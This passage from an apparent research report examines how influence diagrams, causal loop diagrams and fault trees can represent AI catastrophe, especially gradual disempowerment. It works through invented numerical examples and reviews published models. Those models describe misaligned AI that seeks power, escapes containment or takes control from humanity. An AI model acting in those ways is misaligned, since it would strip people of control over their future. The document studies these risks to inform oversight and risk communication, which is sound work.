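Slow harm is therefore no obstacle, but feedback is a real one. Call the nodes with arrows pointing directly at a node its parents. For any acyclic diagram with nodes X₁ to Xₙ, the probability of a full combination of values is

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The radon formula is a five-node example of this. The products always add up to one because an analyst can sum over the nodes one at a time. In an acyclic diagram, the analyst can list the nodes so that parents come before children. The last node on the list has no children, so it appears in only one factor, and the probabilities of its possible values add up to one whatever values the earlier nodes take. Summing over it therefore removes that factor, and the analyst can do the same for the node before it, until only the number one is left.

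In a loop, every node is a parent of another, so the analyst has no last node to cross off. Take two AI companies, A and B, that can each check their products thoroughly or lightly, and suppose that each matches the other with probability 90%. Multiplying the two tables gives:

| A's checks | B's checks | P(A \| B) × P(B \| A) |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Thorough | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Thorough | Light | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
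| Light | Thorough | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Light | Light | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

The four products add up to 1.64. Dividing each by 1.64 would make them add up to one, but then the companies would match about 99% of the time, which contradicts the 90% in both tables. If the tables instead say that A always copies B and B always does the opposite of A, all four products are zero, and no set of probabilities can satisfy both rules. But the companies could follow both rules if each reacted to what the other did last month, and they would then cycle through the four combinations forever.

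Decision analysts therefore ban loops. "No Loops" is the first rule in *Influence Diagrams*, a handbook's guide to drawing these diagrams. In the example of the two companies, an analyst can avoid the loop by giving each company a separate node for each month. *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models* (Spirtes, 2013) describes a chart with a loop as shorthand for an infinite acyclic chart that contains every variable at every moment. An analyst who cuts off that infinite chart after a fixed number of periods gets an unrolled diagram, which obeys all the usual rules.

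Competitive erosion of oversight makes a good test. Suppose that A and B both start with a full programme of checks, which counts as 100%, and that in each round both set their checking at 90% of the other's level in the previous round:

Aₜ = 0.9 × Bₜ₋₁ and Bₜ = 0.9 × Aₜ₋₁

The arrows run from A₀ to B₁ and from B₀ to A₁, then from A₁ to B₂ and from B₁ to A₂, and so on. Every arrow points forward in time, so no path leads back to its start, and the formula becomes

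P(all levels) = P(A₀) × P(B₀) × P(A₁ | B₀) × P(B₁ | A₀) × P(A₂ | B₁) × P(B₂ | A₁) × …

Both companies follow the same path. The bottom row of the table adds a law that forbids anyone to check at less than 60%.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking without a floor (%) | 100 | 90 | 81 | 73 | 66 | 59 | 53 | 48 | 43 | 39 | 35 |
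| Checking with a 60% floor (%) | 100 | 90 | 81 | 73 | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Without the law, checking falls to about 35% after ten rounds, although neither company ever undercuts the other by more than a tenth. With the law, the fall stops in round five, when the rule of thumb would have taken both companies to 59%, just below the floor. The rule gives a level below the floor in every later round too, so both companies stay at the floor. In the diagram, the floor is one extra node, a decision by the legislature, with an arrow to each company's level in every round after the start. The numbers are invented, and real companies would not follow a rule so exactly. An expert could replace the fixed 90% with a range of likely responses without changing any arrows.

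Unrolling makes the chart larger. Ten rounds for two companies take 22 nodes and 20 arrows, and the floor adds another 20 arrows. *Cycles in Causal Learning* (2020) notes that unrolling also uses data less efficiently. Argolo (2026), writing about hormones and heartbeats in *Feedback loops and circular causality*, objects that the unrolled chart can grow without limit and obscures the simple picture of a cycle. But if the companies' rule stays the same from round to round, experts have to supply it only once, so the extra size mostly affects whoever has to read the chart. Software can make the chart easier to read. Lumina's *Simple influence diagram*, a page about the company's own Analytica program, describes a marketing budget that raises market share, which raises revenue, which pays for the next marketing budget. Analytica allows this loop if one arrow in it carries a time lag, and it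 draws that arrow as a dashed line.

The person drawing the chart also has to choose the length of a round and the number of rounds. With one-month rounds, checking collapses within a year. With two-year rounds, the same nodes and arrows describe a decline over two decades that people might not notice. A chart that stopped after three rounds would show checking at 73%, which looks like a modest drop, but after twenty rounds it would be about 12%.

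Mathematicians have built causal models that allow loops, although standard influence diagrams do not. Economists, for example, use pairs of equations in which two quantities determine each other to describe a process that has already settled down. For the two companies, the only pair of levels that satisfies both rules is zero and zero. This correctly gives the end of the race but not how long it takes, and the time available to intervene is much of what matters about a gradual risk.

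Loops also make it harder to divide the work between experts. In an acyclic diagram, someone who knows all of a node's parents learns nothing more about it from other nodes, except those further along its own arrows. Suppose, though, that A's checking depends on B's checking and on pressure from A's investors, and that B's checking depends on A's checking and on pressure from B's investors. Spirtes shows that the rule fails in a loop of this kind. Someone who knows how hard B's investors are pressing and how thoroughly A checks can still learn about B from the pressure on A, because if A checks thoroughly despite heavy pressure, B is probably checking thoroughly too. A specialist on B therefore can't fill in B's table from its parents alone.

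Even when the equations have a single solution, the usual way of reading a chart can go wrong. Neal (2011), in *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, gives a counterexample and suggests adding a stronger condition, such as a process that is sure to arrive at that solution. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) identifies a class of models with loops that are much easier to work with, but a team of social scientists and AI experts would have to know that its model belonged to this class.

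### Causal loop diagrams and single chains

A causal loop diagram of the same race needs only two nodes, A's checking and B's checking, with a curved arrow in each direction. Each arrow has a plus sign, which means that the effect moves in the same direction as the cause if everything else stays equal; a minus sign would mean that it moves in the opposite direction. *Financial toxicity among cancer survivors* explains that a loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing and amplifies a disturbance, while a loop with an odd number is balancing and counteracts it. The race between A and B has no minus signs, and zero counts as even, so it is reinforcing. A regulator who tightened the law whenever checking fell would add a balancing loop, with a minus sign on the arrow from checking to the strictness of the law and a plus sign on the arrow back. Protest and strikes, which Jedlička thinks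 are neglected in accounts of gradual risk, would also add balancing loops.

The signs don't show how strong the effects are. If each company aimed for 110% of its rival's level, the same two plus signs would describe a race to the top. If each aimed for 90% of its rival's level plus ten percentage points, two companies that began at 100% would stay there, and two that began at 50% would gradually climb back toward 100%. In the example, the decline slows from ten points in the first round to under four in the tenth, though a reader may take "reinforcing" to mean that it speeds up.

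Schaffernicht, who taught system dynamics to business students, found that they had trouble with the signs. A plus sign from the birth rate to the population means that if the birth rate falls, the population ends up smaller than it would otherwise have been, though it may still be growing. Gradual AI risks involve many such pairs of a rate and a total. If firms replace workers with AI more slowly than before, the number of workers they have replaced still goes up. Causal loop diagrams do not distinguish rates from totals, and Schaffernicht concludes that only experienced modellers should use them. That seems too strict for a chart meant mainly to start a discussion, but the missing distinction is a good reason not to rely on the signs to predict what will happen.

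*Long drives and red tape*, a paper on veterans' access to doctors, explains that the arrows in a causal loop diagram record what the people who drew it believe, which is less than formal causal inference would establish. This limitation is hardly a reason to prefer an influence diagram for AI, because an expert model of gradual disempowerment would also consist mostly of untested beliefs.

The simplest alternative is a chain with three nodes:

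competition → less oversight → accident

This is a valid influence diagram, and everything in it may be true. It uses a technique Argolo describes, packing a whole cycle into one node and accepting the loss of detail inside it. Here, the node "less oversight" hides that each company's cuts cause the other's. A reader could reasonably conclude that competition lowers oversight once, by a fixed amount. If the node has only the states yes and no, the diagram also cannot distinguish checking at 90% from checking at 35%.

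| | Unrolled diagram | Causal loop diagram | Single chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes for checking over ten rounds | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| Shows the companies reacting to each other | Yes, spread over many nodes | Yes, at a glance | No |
| Can give the level in round ten | Yes | No | No |
| Can show when the legal floor takes effect | Yes | No | No |
| Can hold probabilities | Yes | No | Yes |

The legal floor best illustrates what the chain loses. For four rounds the law makes no difference because both companies are still above 60%, so it would look useless if judged by its early results. From round five, only the law keeps checking from falling further. An arrow from "law" to "less oversight" is correct but can't show this delayed effect.

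The unrolled diagram does best in the table partly because it has numbers. Many expert models have none, and without numbers an unrolled diagram can't give the level in round ten either. It still shows the order of events but needs a great many nodes, and the causal loop diagram shows the cycle far more clearly. The case for unrolling is therefore weaker for researchers who want a purely qualitative expert model, and it depends largely on whether lay readers can follow a loop.

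### Thresholds and interacting harms

An arrow shows that one thing affects another, and the table behind it shows how. In Wellman and colleagues' example of an aircraft engine, an arrow leads from a bearing fault to smoke. The chance of heavy smoke is 75% if the bearing is faulty and 1% if it isn't. If the 75% were changed to 2%, a fault would barely affect the chance of heavy smoke, but the arrow would look the same.

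The mathematics can therefore represent thresholds, but the drawing doesn't show them. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident is 1% when a company's level of checking is above 50%, and 20% when it is below. An analyst who divides checking into two states at 50% can record this exactly, with two numbers. If the states are instead high (above 70%), medium (40% to 70%) and low (below 40%), the threshold falls inside the medium band. If all levels within that band are equally likely, its entry should be about 7%, which is far too high for a company at 65% and far too low for one at 45%. The three entries would then be 1%, 7% and 20%, which wrongly suggests that the risk rises gradually as checking falls, when it actually jumps at 50%.

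The thresholds in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario are unknown, but an influence diagram can include an unknown quantity as a node. Suppose experts think the danger point for checking is equally likely to be anywhere between 30% and 70%. After ten rounds of the race without a floor, checking is at 35%, and there is an 88% chance that it has fallen below the danger point. With the floor at 60%, the chance is 25%. The law looks well worth having even though nobody knows where the danger point is. The weak part of the calculation is the range, because experts who have never seen a society collapse in this way have little to base it on.

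Showing a collapse from which society can't recover also requires an unrolled diagram, because permanent and temporary collapse look the same in a diagram that shows each variable only once. In the unrolled diagram, if society has collapsed in one period, the table for the next period gives a 100% chance that it is still collapsed. Changing that to 80% describes a collapse that usually continues into the next period but sometimes ends.

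Accumulative risk raises another difficulty, because many harms act on one outcome and a node's probability table grows exponentially with the number of parents. In the medical diagram that Bielza and colleagues describe, the total cost depends on five treatment decisions with three options each. That makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and experts have to give four probabilities for each (the fifth cost level gets the remainder), or 972 numbers in total. Bielza and colleagues report that a careful interview can take up to half an hour per number, and at that rate this one node would take an expert about twelve working weeks.

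Analysts avoid this by adding up the costs in steps. They calculate a subtotal for the first two treatments, combine it with the third, and so on. If each subtotal has five levels, this takes only 216 numbers. But this method works only if the costs add up, and Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that the harms make each other worse. In another invented example, a cyberattack on a trusting society has a 1% chance of ending in collapse, deep public distrust without an attack also has a 1% chance, and both together have a 30% chance. An analyst who treated the two as separate contributions would estimate about 2% for both together.

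An intermediate node can sometimes simplify the diagram while keeping the interactions. If surveillance, disinformation and unemployment all do their damage by lowering public trust, they can all point to a node for trust, and only trust needs to point to collapse. If they also affect collapse in other ways, the diagram needs more arrows and the table grows again. In a qualitative diagram, two arrows into the same node look the same whether their effects add up or multiply, so a reader who sees only the drawing would miss the central claim of the accumulative hypothesis.

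### Common causes

Correlated failures are much easier to draw. If ten institutions share an AI model, a flaw in that model is one node with ten arrows, which creates no loop. The diagram also distinguishes a common cause from a cascade, where the arrows run from one institution to the next. A cascade would need unrolling only if it could also travel backwards.

Suppose that each of the ten institutions has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is

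0.01 × 0.01 × … × 0.01 = 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

or once in a hundred billion billion years. Now suppose that a tenth of each institution's failures come from a flaw in the shared model, which brings down all ten together. The flaw then occurs with a probability of 0.1% a year, and each institution has a further 0.9% chance of failing for reasons of its own. The chance that all ten fail is about

0.001 + 0.009¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

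or 1 in 1,000. The second term is so small that it makes no practical difference.

Each institution still fails one year in a hundred, and the average number of failures per year among the ten is still 0.1. Someone who counted each institution's failures separately would find nothing unusual, but the chance that all ten fail together has risen by a factor of 10¹⁷. An expert model that treats each institution's reliability separately, however carefully, can therefore miss nearly all of the danger.

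The size of the danger depends on numbers that the arrows do not show. If all the failures came from the shared model, all ten institutions would fail together one year in 100. If only a hundredth of the failures did, all ten would fail together one year in 10,000. If the flaw occurred as often as before but each institution had an even chance of coping with it, all ten would fail together only about once in a million years. The diagram is the same in every case, so a lay reader could learn from it that the institutions share a weakness but not whether to worry about it.

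Buying from two suppliers would help if the suppliers' flaws were independent. If five institutions used each model and each model had the same 0.1% chance of a flaw in a given year, the chance that both models were flawed that year would then be 1 in a million. However, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the flaws affected both models, the chance of losing all ten institutions would rise to about 1 in 2,000. An accurate diagram would then need another node above the two models, perhaps for their shared training data.

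Leaving out a common cause is a worse error than drawing it without a strength. Bielza and colleagues warn that a missing arrow between two nodes means that they are independent, so deleting an arrow to simplify the diagram can misrepresent the problem. If a diagram shows ten institutions with nothing connecting them, it implies that they all fail together with probability 10⁻²⁰. Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions* (1997), passes on a list of reasons why experts disagree, including that they sometimes leave out "common-mode failures", an engineering term for several parts failing in the same way.

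### Outcomes without an end event

The radon diagram can end with a lung cancer node because a doctor can determine whether someone has the disease. The natural counterpart for AI is a node called "catastrophe" with the states yes and no. A sudden takeover fits this node because AI seizes control on a particular day. Gradual disempowerment may have no such day, so someone has to choose how much lost influence counts as a catastrophe, and that choice can decide which risk looks larger.

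Suppose human influence over major decisions is now 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. By some future date, a sudden takeover has a 5% chance of reducing it to 0, and a gradual decline has a 50% chance of reducing it to 40. These numbers are invented too, and the table covers each risk separately.

| How the outcome node counts harm | Sudden takeover | Gradual decline |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe means influence below 20 | 5% | 0% |
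| Catastrophe means influence below 50 | 5% | 50% |
| Average loss of influence | 4 points | 20 points |

With the cut-off at 20, an expert asked what leads to catastrophe would have no reason to draw an arrow from the gradual decline. With the cut-off at 50, the decline becomes ten times as likely as the takeover. Most people use the word "catastrophe" for something close to the lower cut-off, so a yes-or-no node favours sudden scenarios even if nobody intends it to.

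Using the average also involves a value judgment, because it treats a loss of 80 points as only twice as bad as a loss of 40. Many people would think that losing everything, with no way back, is far worse than that. A graded node can instead show each possible outcome with its probability. For the takeover, it would show a 95% chance of staying at 80 and a 5% chance of 0, and for the decline, an even chance of 80 or 40. Readers could then decide for themselves which is worse.

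A graded node is useful only if people agree on what it measures. Decision analysts check this with the clairvoyance test, which SmartOrg's *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) includes in its chapter on probability. A node passes if a clairvoyant, who can see the whole future, could give its value without interpreting the question or asking what it means. "The average radon level in this living room in 2030, in becquerels per cubic metre" passes. "Human influence over major decisions in 2040" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask which decisions, which humans, and what counts as influence.

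The decisions that count can be set out in a list, which might contain national budgets, new laws, the use of military force and the investment plans of the largest companies. There is more disagreement about whose influence to count. If a dozen executives direct everything through AI that obeys them, total human influence may be high even though nearly everyone has lost theirs. Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument expect roughly this outcome, so a single score would hide the point in dispute. The chart needs one node for the influence of the public and another for the influence of the people at the top.

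Influence is the hardest part to define. People could be said to influence a decision if it would have been different had they wanted something different. This is a better definition than counting signatures, because officials can sign whatever an AI system recommends. Nobody can observe this influence directly, but researchers could test part of it by inserting 200 seriously flawed recommendations into the AI advice that officials receive, with safeguards so that none took effect. If officials rejected 150, the score would be 75. This measure would pass the clairvoyance test and would show whether officials still exercise judgement. It would not show whether AI had already shaped what the officials wanted, and there is no comparable test for the cultural part of gradual disempowerment.

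The node also needs a date, and the chance of recovery needs its own node. The clairvoyant would again refuse to answer "Can people regain control?", so the question has to be more specific, such as "Does the score rise above 60 at any time between 2040 and 2100?" The clairvoyant could answer that, although experts would find it extremely hard to put a probability on it.

Analysts who want to calculate the best decision must also follow the second rule in *Influence Diagrams*, "One Value Measure", which means putting influence, deaths and living standards on a single scale. Bielza and colleagues allow several value nodes, but still add their scores together. Experts who disagree about whether losing control is bad in itself would weight these outcomes differently, and no evidence about AI would settle that disagreement. An expert model for risk communication can avoid it because nobody has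 to calculate a best decision from the model. It can show the three outcomes separately and let readers weigh them.

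## What have existing diagrams of AI catastrophe done with gradual pathways?

A team comparing lay beliefs about AI catastrophe with an expert model could use one of several published diagrams. Researchers have been drawing them since at least 2016, mostly to analyse the risk or to sort out disagreements among specialists. The older diagrams cover almost only takeover. Some newer ones include gradual pathways, but in less detail or as one-way chains.

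### Takeover as a list of conditions

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) combines an influence diagram with a fault tree, a chart nuclear engineers use to work out how a reactor could fail. A fault tree starts from one bad outcome, the top event, and branches downward into its possible causes. Causes joined by an AND gate must all happen to produce the event above them, while any one is enough at an OR gate.

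The top event here is a global catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than people. It requires six conditions, all joined by AND gates:

1. An AI could become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
2. Someone builds an AI that can start this process.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

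Some of these conditions have many parts. For the fourth, Barrett and Baum distinguish three kinds of attempt, five ways each can fail, and whether the failure happens before or during the AI's rapid improvement, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 nodes at the bottom of that branch. Five other nodes represent decisions that could lower the risk, such as setting up boards to review dangerous research.

The only gradual pathway in the tree is a group of nodes for a "soft takeoff", in which a single AI improves slowly enough that people have time to intervene. The tree has no nodes for people losing their jobs or political influence to ordinary AI systems.

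An important reason for this omission is Barrett and Baum's working assumption that humanity losing control of its future is not in itself a catastrophe. Under that assumption, gradual disempowerment could reach the top event only by causing some further disaster. Barrett and Baum call the assumption contestable and do not adopt it as their own view. The ban on loops doesn't explain the omission. Repeated self-improvement is also a feedback loop, and they put it inside the takeoff nodes. They could have put a race between companies inside a node in the same way.

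The diagrams also mark uncertainty about how safety measures combine. The label "AND/OR?" appears on gates where it is unclear whether a disaster needs several measures to fail or only one. If two measures each had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of disaster would be 25% if both had to fail (AND) and 75% if one failure were enough (OR).

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith does count the loss of control as a catastrophe. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out an argument in six premises, which in simplified form are:

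1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan, understands its situation and outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use it.
3. Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage.
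5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies these to get the probability of the whole story. His original answer was about 5%. Multiplying many probabilities gives a low number even if each premise is fairly likely. Six premises at 60% each, for example, give 0.6⁶, or just under 5%.

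The chain leaves room for a slow takeover. Carlsmith puts less weight than some other writers on a very rapid jump in AI's abilities or on one actor dominating the world. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that the power-seeking has to disempower humanity only "in aggregate", so the disempowerment could be the combined effect of many systems. But the third and fourth premises require misalignment, so the chain leaves out any loss of control to AI systems that all do as they are told. If there were also a 10% chance of permanently losing control in that way, Carlsmith's chain would still give 5%. If the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.90), or 14.5%.

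Other researchers have turned the chain into a Bayesian network, which is an influence diagram without decision nodes. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter about using language models to draw such networks from written arguments, includes a small sample network with a node for the loss of human control over the future. The probability of catastrophe is 95% if that node is true and 0.1% if it is false. Gradual disempowerment could be added with one extra arrow into this node, because the node's definition doesn't specify how people lost control.

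The same chapter overstates how well Bayesian networks handle feedback. It lists feedback loops among the things a tool for AI policy must capture, and concludes that Bayesian networks meet every requirement on the list. But an ordinary Bayesian network is acyclic, so it can represent feedback only if someone unrolls the loops into successive time steps.

### A map that includes gradual outcomes

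The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project gave gradual pathways their own nodes. According to its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the team used a large literature review and consulted experts. They extended an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that mapped the main disagreements about AI risk.

*Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, the part of the project about how things could go wrong, divides the outcomes into two groups. In the first, one AI project or coalition gains enough of an advantage to control the world and uses it disastrously. The people running the project might be to blame, so this group covers extreme misuse as well as misalignment. In the second group, nobody gains such an advantage, and AI systems acquire influence bit by bit across society. The map has three outcomes of this second kind:

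| Outcome | What happens | Requires misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | Many AI systems pursue poor substitutes for what people want, and civilisation goes permanently off course | Yes |
| Correlated automation failure | Many AI systems seek influence and together take power from people | Yes |
| Extreme Moloch | AI helps each person or group get what it wants, but competition between them destroys most of what they value | No |

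"Moloch" comes from the title of an essay about destructive competition. The second label could mislead, because the AI systems in that outcome take power. The map has no separate outcome for failures with a common cause, such as a flaw in a shared model.

The project also partly addresses the problem that a gradual process may have no final event. Its end nodes are points of no return, after which an existential catastrophe is very likely, and the team did not model the catastrophe itself in detail. The map can therefore include a gradual loss of human control over the future without needing a war or a plague at the end. However, each end node is still either true or false. The team acknowledges that "the logic is more binary than we think is justified", and that the map ignores the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control.

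The map covers takeover in far more detail than Extreme Moloch. For takeover, it has three routes to a decisive advantage, plus modules on how fast AI improves and why it might seek influence. One of these modules calculates how long a leading project would take to outgrow the rest of the world economy. Extreme Moloch has only two conditions: nobody gains a decisive advantage, and extreme competition destroys things of value. The second condition is little more than a restatement of the outcome. The map doesn't show who competes, what they sacrifice first, or what might stop them.

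Feedback is missing too. In the project's description, society becomes dependent on AI if there are strong incentives to take people out of decisions and if AI makes the economy grow much faster. Dependence could in turn strengthen those incentives, because an organisation that has lost its skilled staff finds it harder to put people back in charge, but the description doesn't include this effect.

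The gradual outcomes do not appear in the project's later software model, whose roughly 150 elements include no calculation for slow-rolling catastrophe or extreme Moloch. The team built the model in Analytica, a program that displays a model as an influence diagram and calculates with the probabilities behind it. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* explains that Carlsmith's argument forms the detailed part of the model. Users enter a probability for each of the argument's six premises, or choose estimates from experts who had reviewed Carlsmith's report. The median reviewer's answers implied a chance of catastrophe of about 9%. The model can also give weight to broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of doom have failed, and it shows how widely the experts disagree.

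The team presented this as a starting point and hoped to add competing models, but that would have taken a lot of expert time. The thesis estimates that turning a single argument into a formal model by hand took 200 to 400 hours, though this is not a recorded figure. Carlsmith had already supplied a sequence of premises with probabilities, so his argument needed much less preparation than a loosely described slow catastrophe would have.

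Participants in a workshop on the software model warned that concentrating on misaligned, power-seeking AI would overlook catastrophes with no "bad actor". They also disliked the model's test for the fourth premise, which was a trillion dollars of damage on the way to takeover. An AI could gain power through legitimate business and quiet manipulation without causing that much damage, so the test could miss even some takeovers by misaligned AI if they happen slowly enough.

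### Risk assessment for one system at a time

Probabilistic risk assessment is used in safety studies of nuclear plants and spacecraft. Engineers list the ways a system could fail, estimate the chance of each step and combine the results. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to general-purpose AI. An assessor starts from features of an AI system, such as its abilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, and traces how each could lead to harm in society. The assessor also works backwards from possible harms to the features that would make them possible. Because there is little past data, the estimates are broad bands, such as "between one in a thousand and one in a hundred".

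This framework has no single end node, so it does not require a takeover or any other final event. It also explicitly includes indirect harms that spread through society. However, each assessment covers only one AI system, which makes gradual pathways difficult to capture. If 1,000 different systems each replaced humans in 0.05% of a country's important decisions, an assessor could fairly rate every one as harmless to human influence, although together they would make half of those decisions. Wisakanto and colleagues leave feedback loops and correlated failures across several systems to future work with network models.

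In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 experts and find no consensus yet on which kind of diagram suits which risk. They focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some forms of loss of control. They exclude the displacement of workers, which is the usual first step of gradual disempowerment.

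Their discussion shows that feedback is a problem for misuse as well. Most current models show one line of attack against a fixed defence, but real defenders respond, and attackers then change their tactics. Modellers could draw each round of this exchange separately, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this would require many more estimates. Modellers could instead keep the diagram simple and redraw it often. That may be sensible for cyberattacks, where the situation changes from month to month, but it would be less useful for a slow decline, since each new diagram could look much like the last.

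### Gradual loss of control as a flowchart

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, comes closest to treating gradual pathways, misalignment and misuse side by side. Chin covers six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Each one gets a rating on seven dimensions and a flowchart of its own. The ratings for the two kinds of loss of control are very different:

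| Dimension | What the rating describes | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether someone means to do harm | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Whether people or AI systems cause the harm | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether one agent or several interacting agents cause it | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
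| Linearity | Whether causes run in a line or involve loops, cascades and the like | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Whether it is a direct effect or follows from an earlier effect | First-order | Variable |

For gradual loss of control, Chin regards the interaction of many agents and the non-linear causes as the key characteristics. The flowchart shows neither. As Chin describes it, the path is:

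capable AI → widespread use of AI → people displaced from viable jobs → people unable to afford basic needs

The drawing gives a gradual risk the same standing as a takeover or a biological attack. It includes no malicious actors and doesn't require any AI to be misaligned. It also helps show where governments could act. Chin points out that nobody will want to prevent AI from becoming useful, so most safeguards have to come later in the chain, in how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their income.

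But the chart omits the competition that pushes firms to adopt AI, and it doesn't show how displaced workers' loss of political influence feeds back into the use of AI. Without that feedback loop, the chart shows only automation followed by poverty, a risk that people could also have charted for earlier machines.

The last step is an even bigger problem. Chin names the consequence of this pathway as people losing autonomy, but the flowchart ends with people being unable to afford to live. If a country taxed AI companies and paid every citizen a generous income, that final step would never happen there, but the citizens might have no influence left over their government. Meeting people's social and economic needs, one of the safeguards Chin recommends, would therefore prevent the flowchart's last step without necessarily preventing the loss of control.

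As an example of a second-order effect, Chin writes that if AI causes mass unemployment, political instability and the breakdown of society may follow. The flowchart for gradual loss of control includes the unemployment but omits these political effects. Chin's ratings for this pathway are also inconsistent. The section on gradual loss of control rates both order and competency as variable, but the summary table lists them as first-order and competent.

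It is unclear which risk the chart represents. Chin's definition of gradual loss of control is Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, including the triggering event. The flowchart comes from a gradual disempowerment scenario and has no trigger. The historical comparison is the Flash Crash of 2010, a fast loop between trading programs. These are three different mechanisms, and an interview respondent who described any one of them could be right about "gradual loss of control" while mentioning little of what is in the chart.

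Drawing the six risks separately hides the connections between them. The chart for geopolitical conflict runs from a race to develop AI, through rising tension, to war. That race might also cause companies to cut safety checks or governments to automate faster, but no arrow leads from it to the chart for gradual loss of control. The accumulative hypothesis depends on such interactions. Chin acknowledges that real risks are interconnected and might combine into a "polycrisis", and lists as a limitation that each pathway shows only one scenario for its risk.

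This limitation also applies to the sudden risks. The flowchart for sudden loss of control follows a work of fiction in which a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and drones and kills everyone. It is no more detailed than the chart for gradual loss of control. But Chin rates sudden loss of control as linear, which fits a one-way chart. For non-linear risks, Chin recommends other techniques, including Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how a whole system keeps its parts under control. Applying that advice to the fourth flowchart would have produced a very different drawing.

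### What a narrow diagram is good for

The diagrams differ more in what they count as the end of the story than in how they handle loops:

| Diagram | End node | Gradual pathways | Most detailed part | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Catastrophe caused by a superintelligence | None, apart from slow self-improvement by AI | How attempts to make AI safe fail | Packed into nodes |
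| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe through disempowerment | Slow takeover by misaligned AI | Six premises | None |
| *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* | Several points of no return | Three outcomes | How one project gains a decisive advantage | None described |
| The project's later software model | Existential catastrophe | Same as Carlsmith | Expert estimates for the six premises | None |
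| Wisakanto and colleagues | Many kinds of harm to society | Possible, but for one AI system at a time | Features of the AI system | Left to future work |
| Chin | A different harm for each risk | One chain, through lost jobs | Similar for all six risks | None described |

Leaving gradual pathways out is not necessarily a mistake, since a diagram can reasonably cover one route to catastrophe and omit others. Carlsmith acknowledges many other reasons to worry about AI, including other possible existential catastrophes, but limits the report to power-seeking. Barrett and Baum likewise defend their narrow scope by arguing that takeover by a superintelligence had attracted enough attention to deserve its own treatment.

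Experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues gave another argument for narrow diagrams. They expected the field to need several models because different decisions call for different ones. A regulator who wants to know whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold needs a model that is precise near that threshold. Someone choosing between safeguards needs one that shows how each safeguard interrupts the causes of harm. Using one model for both purposes could distort both answers. Having several models also makes it possible to compare their results. If two models give different estimates of the total damage but rank the safeguards in the same order, a government has some reason to trust the ranking.

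This is a good defence of the diagrams for their intended purposes. It does not justify using one of them as the standard for what people should know about AI catastrophe in general, just as a radon diagram could not be the standard for everything that harms the lungs. The workshop participants themselves warned that a model of a few scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk. Having several models also helps only if somebody builds the missing ones, and these diagrams cover gradual pathways with only three outcomes, drawn with little detail, and one short flowchart.

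### Comparisons with lay beliefs

No published study appears to have drawn an influence diagram of AI catastrophe and compared it with interviews of lay people. *Big Picture AI Safety* resembles part of this procedure. It is based on 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts, conducted partly because many of their opinions are shared only in conversation or not at all. Interviews like these could supply the material for an expert model and might reveal pathways that the published diagrams lack, but they cover only the expert half of the comparison.

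A German survey covers both experts and the public, but without a diagram. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, reports that Philipp Brauner and colleagues set out to map the mental models of both groups. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts to rate 71 statements about AI's abilities and effects, on subjects from health care to war. Participants rated how likely, risky, and beneficial each one was, and how good or bad it was overall.

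In this survey, "mental model" means a pattern of ratings. The survey can show that the public considers something more dangerous than experts do, but not what people think would cause it or what would follow. Two people might give the risk of AI replacing workers the same high rating, one because of the lost wages and the other because a government that no longer needs workers could ignore them. The mental models approach would separate those two beliefs, provided the expert model had a node for each.

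## How have other slow risks been drawn, and can lay readers follow them?

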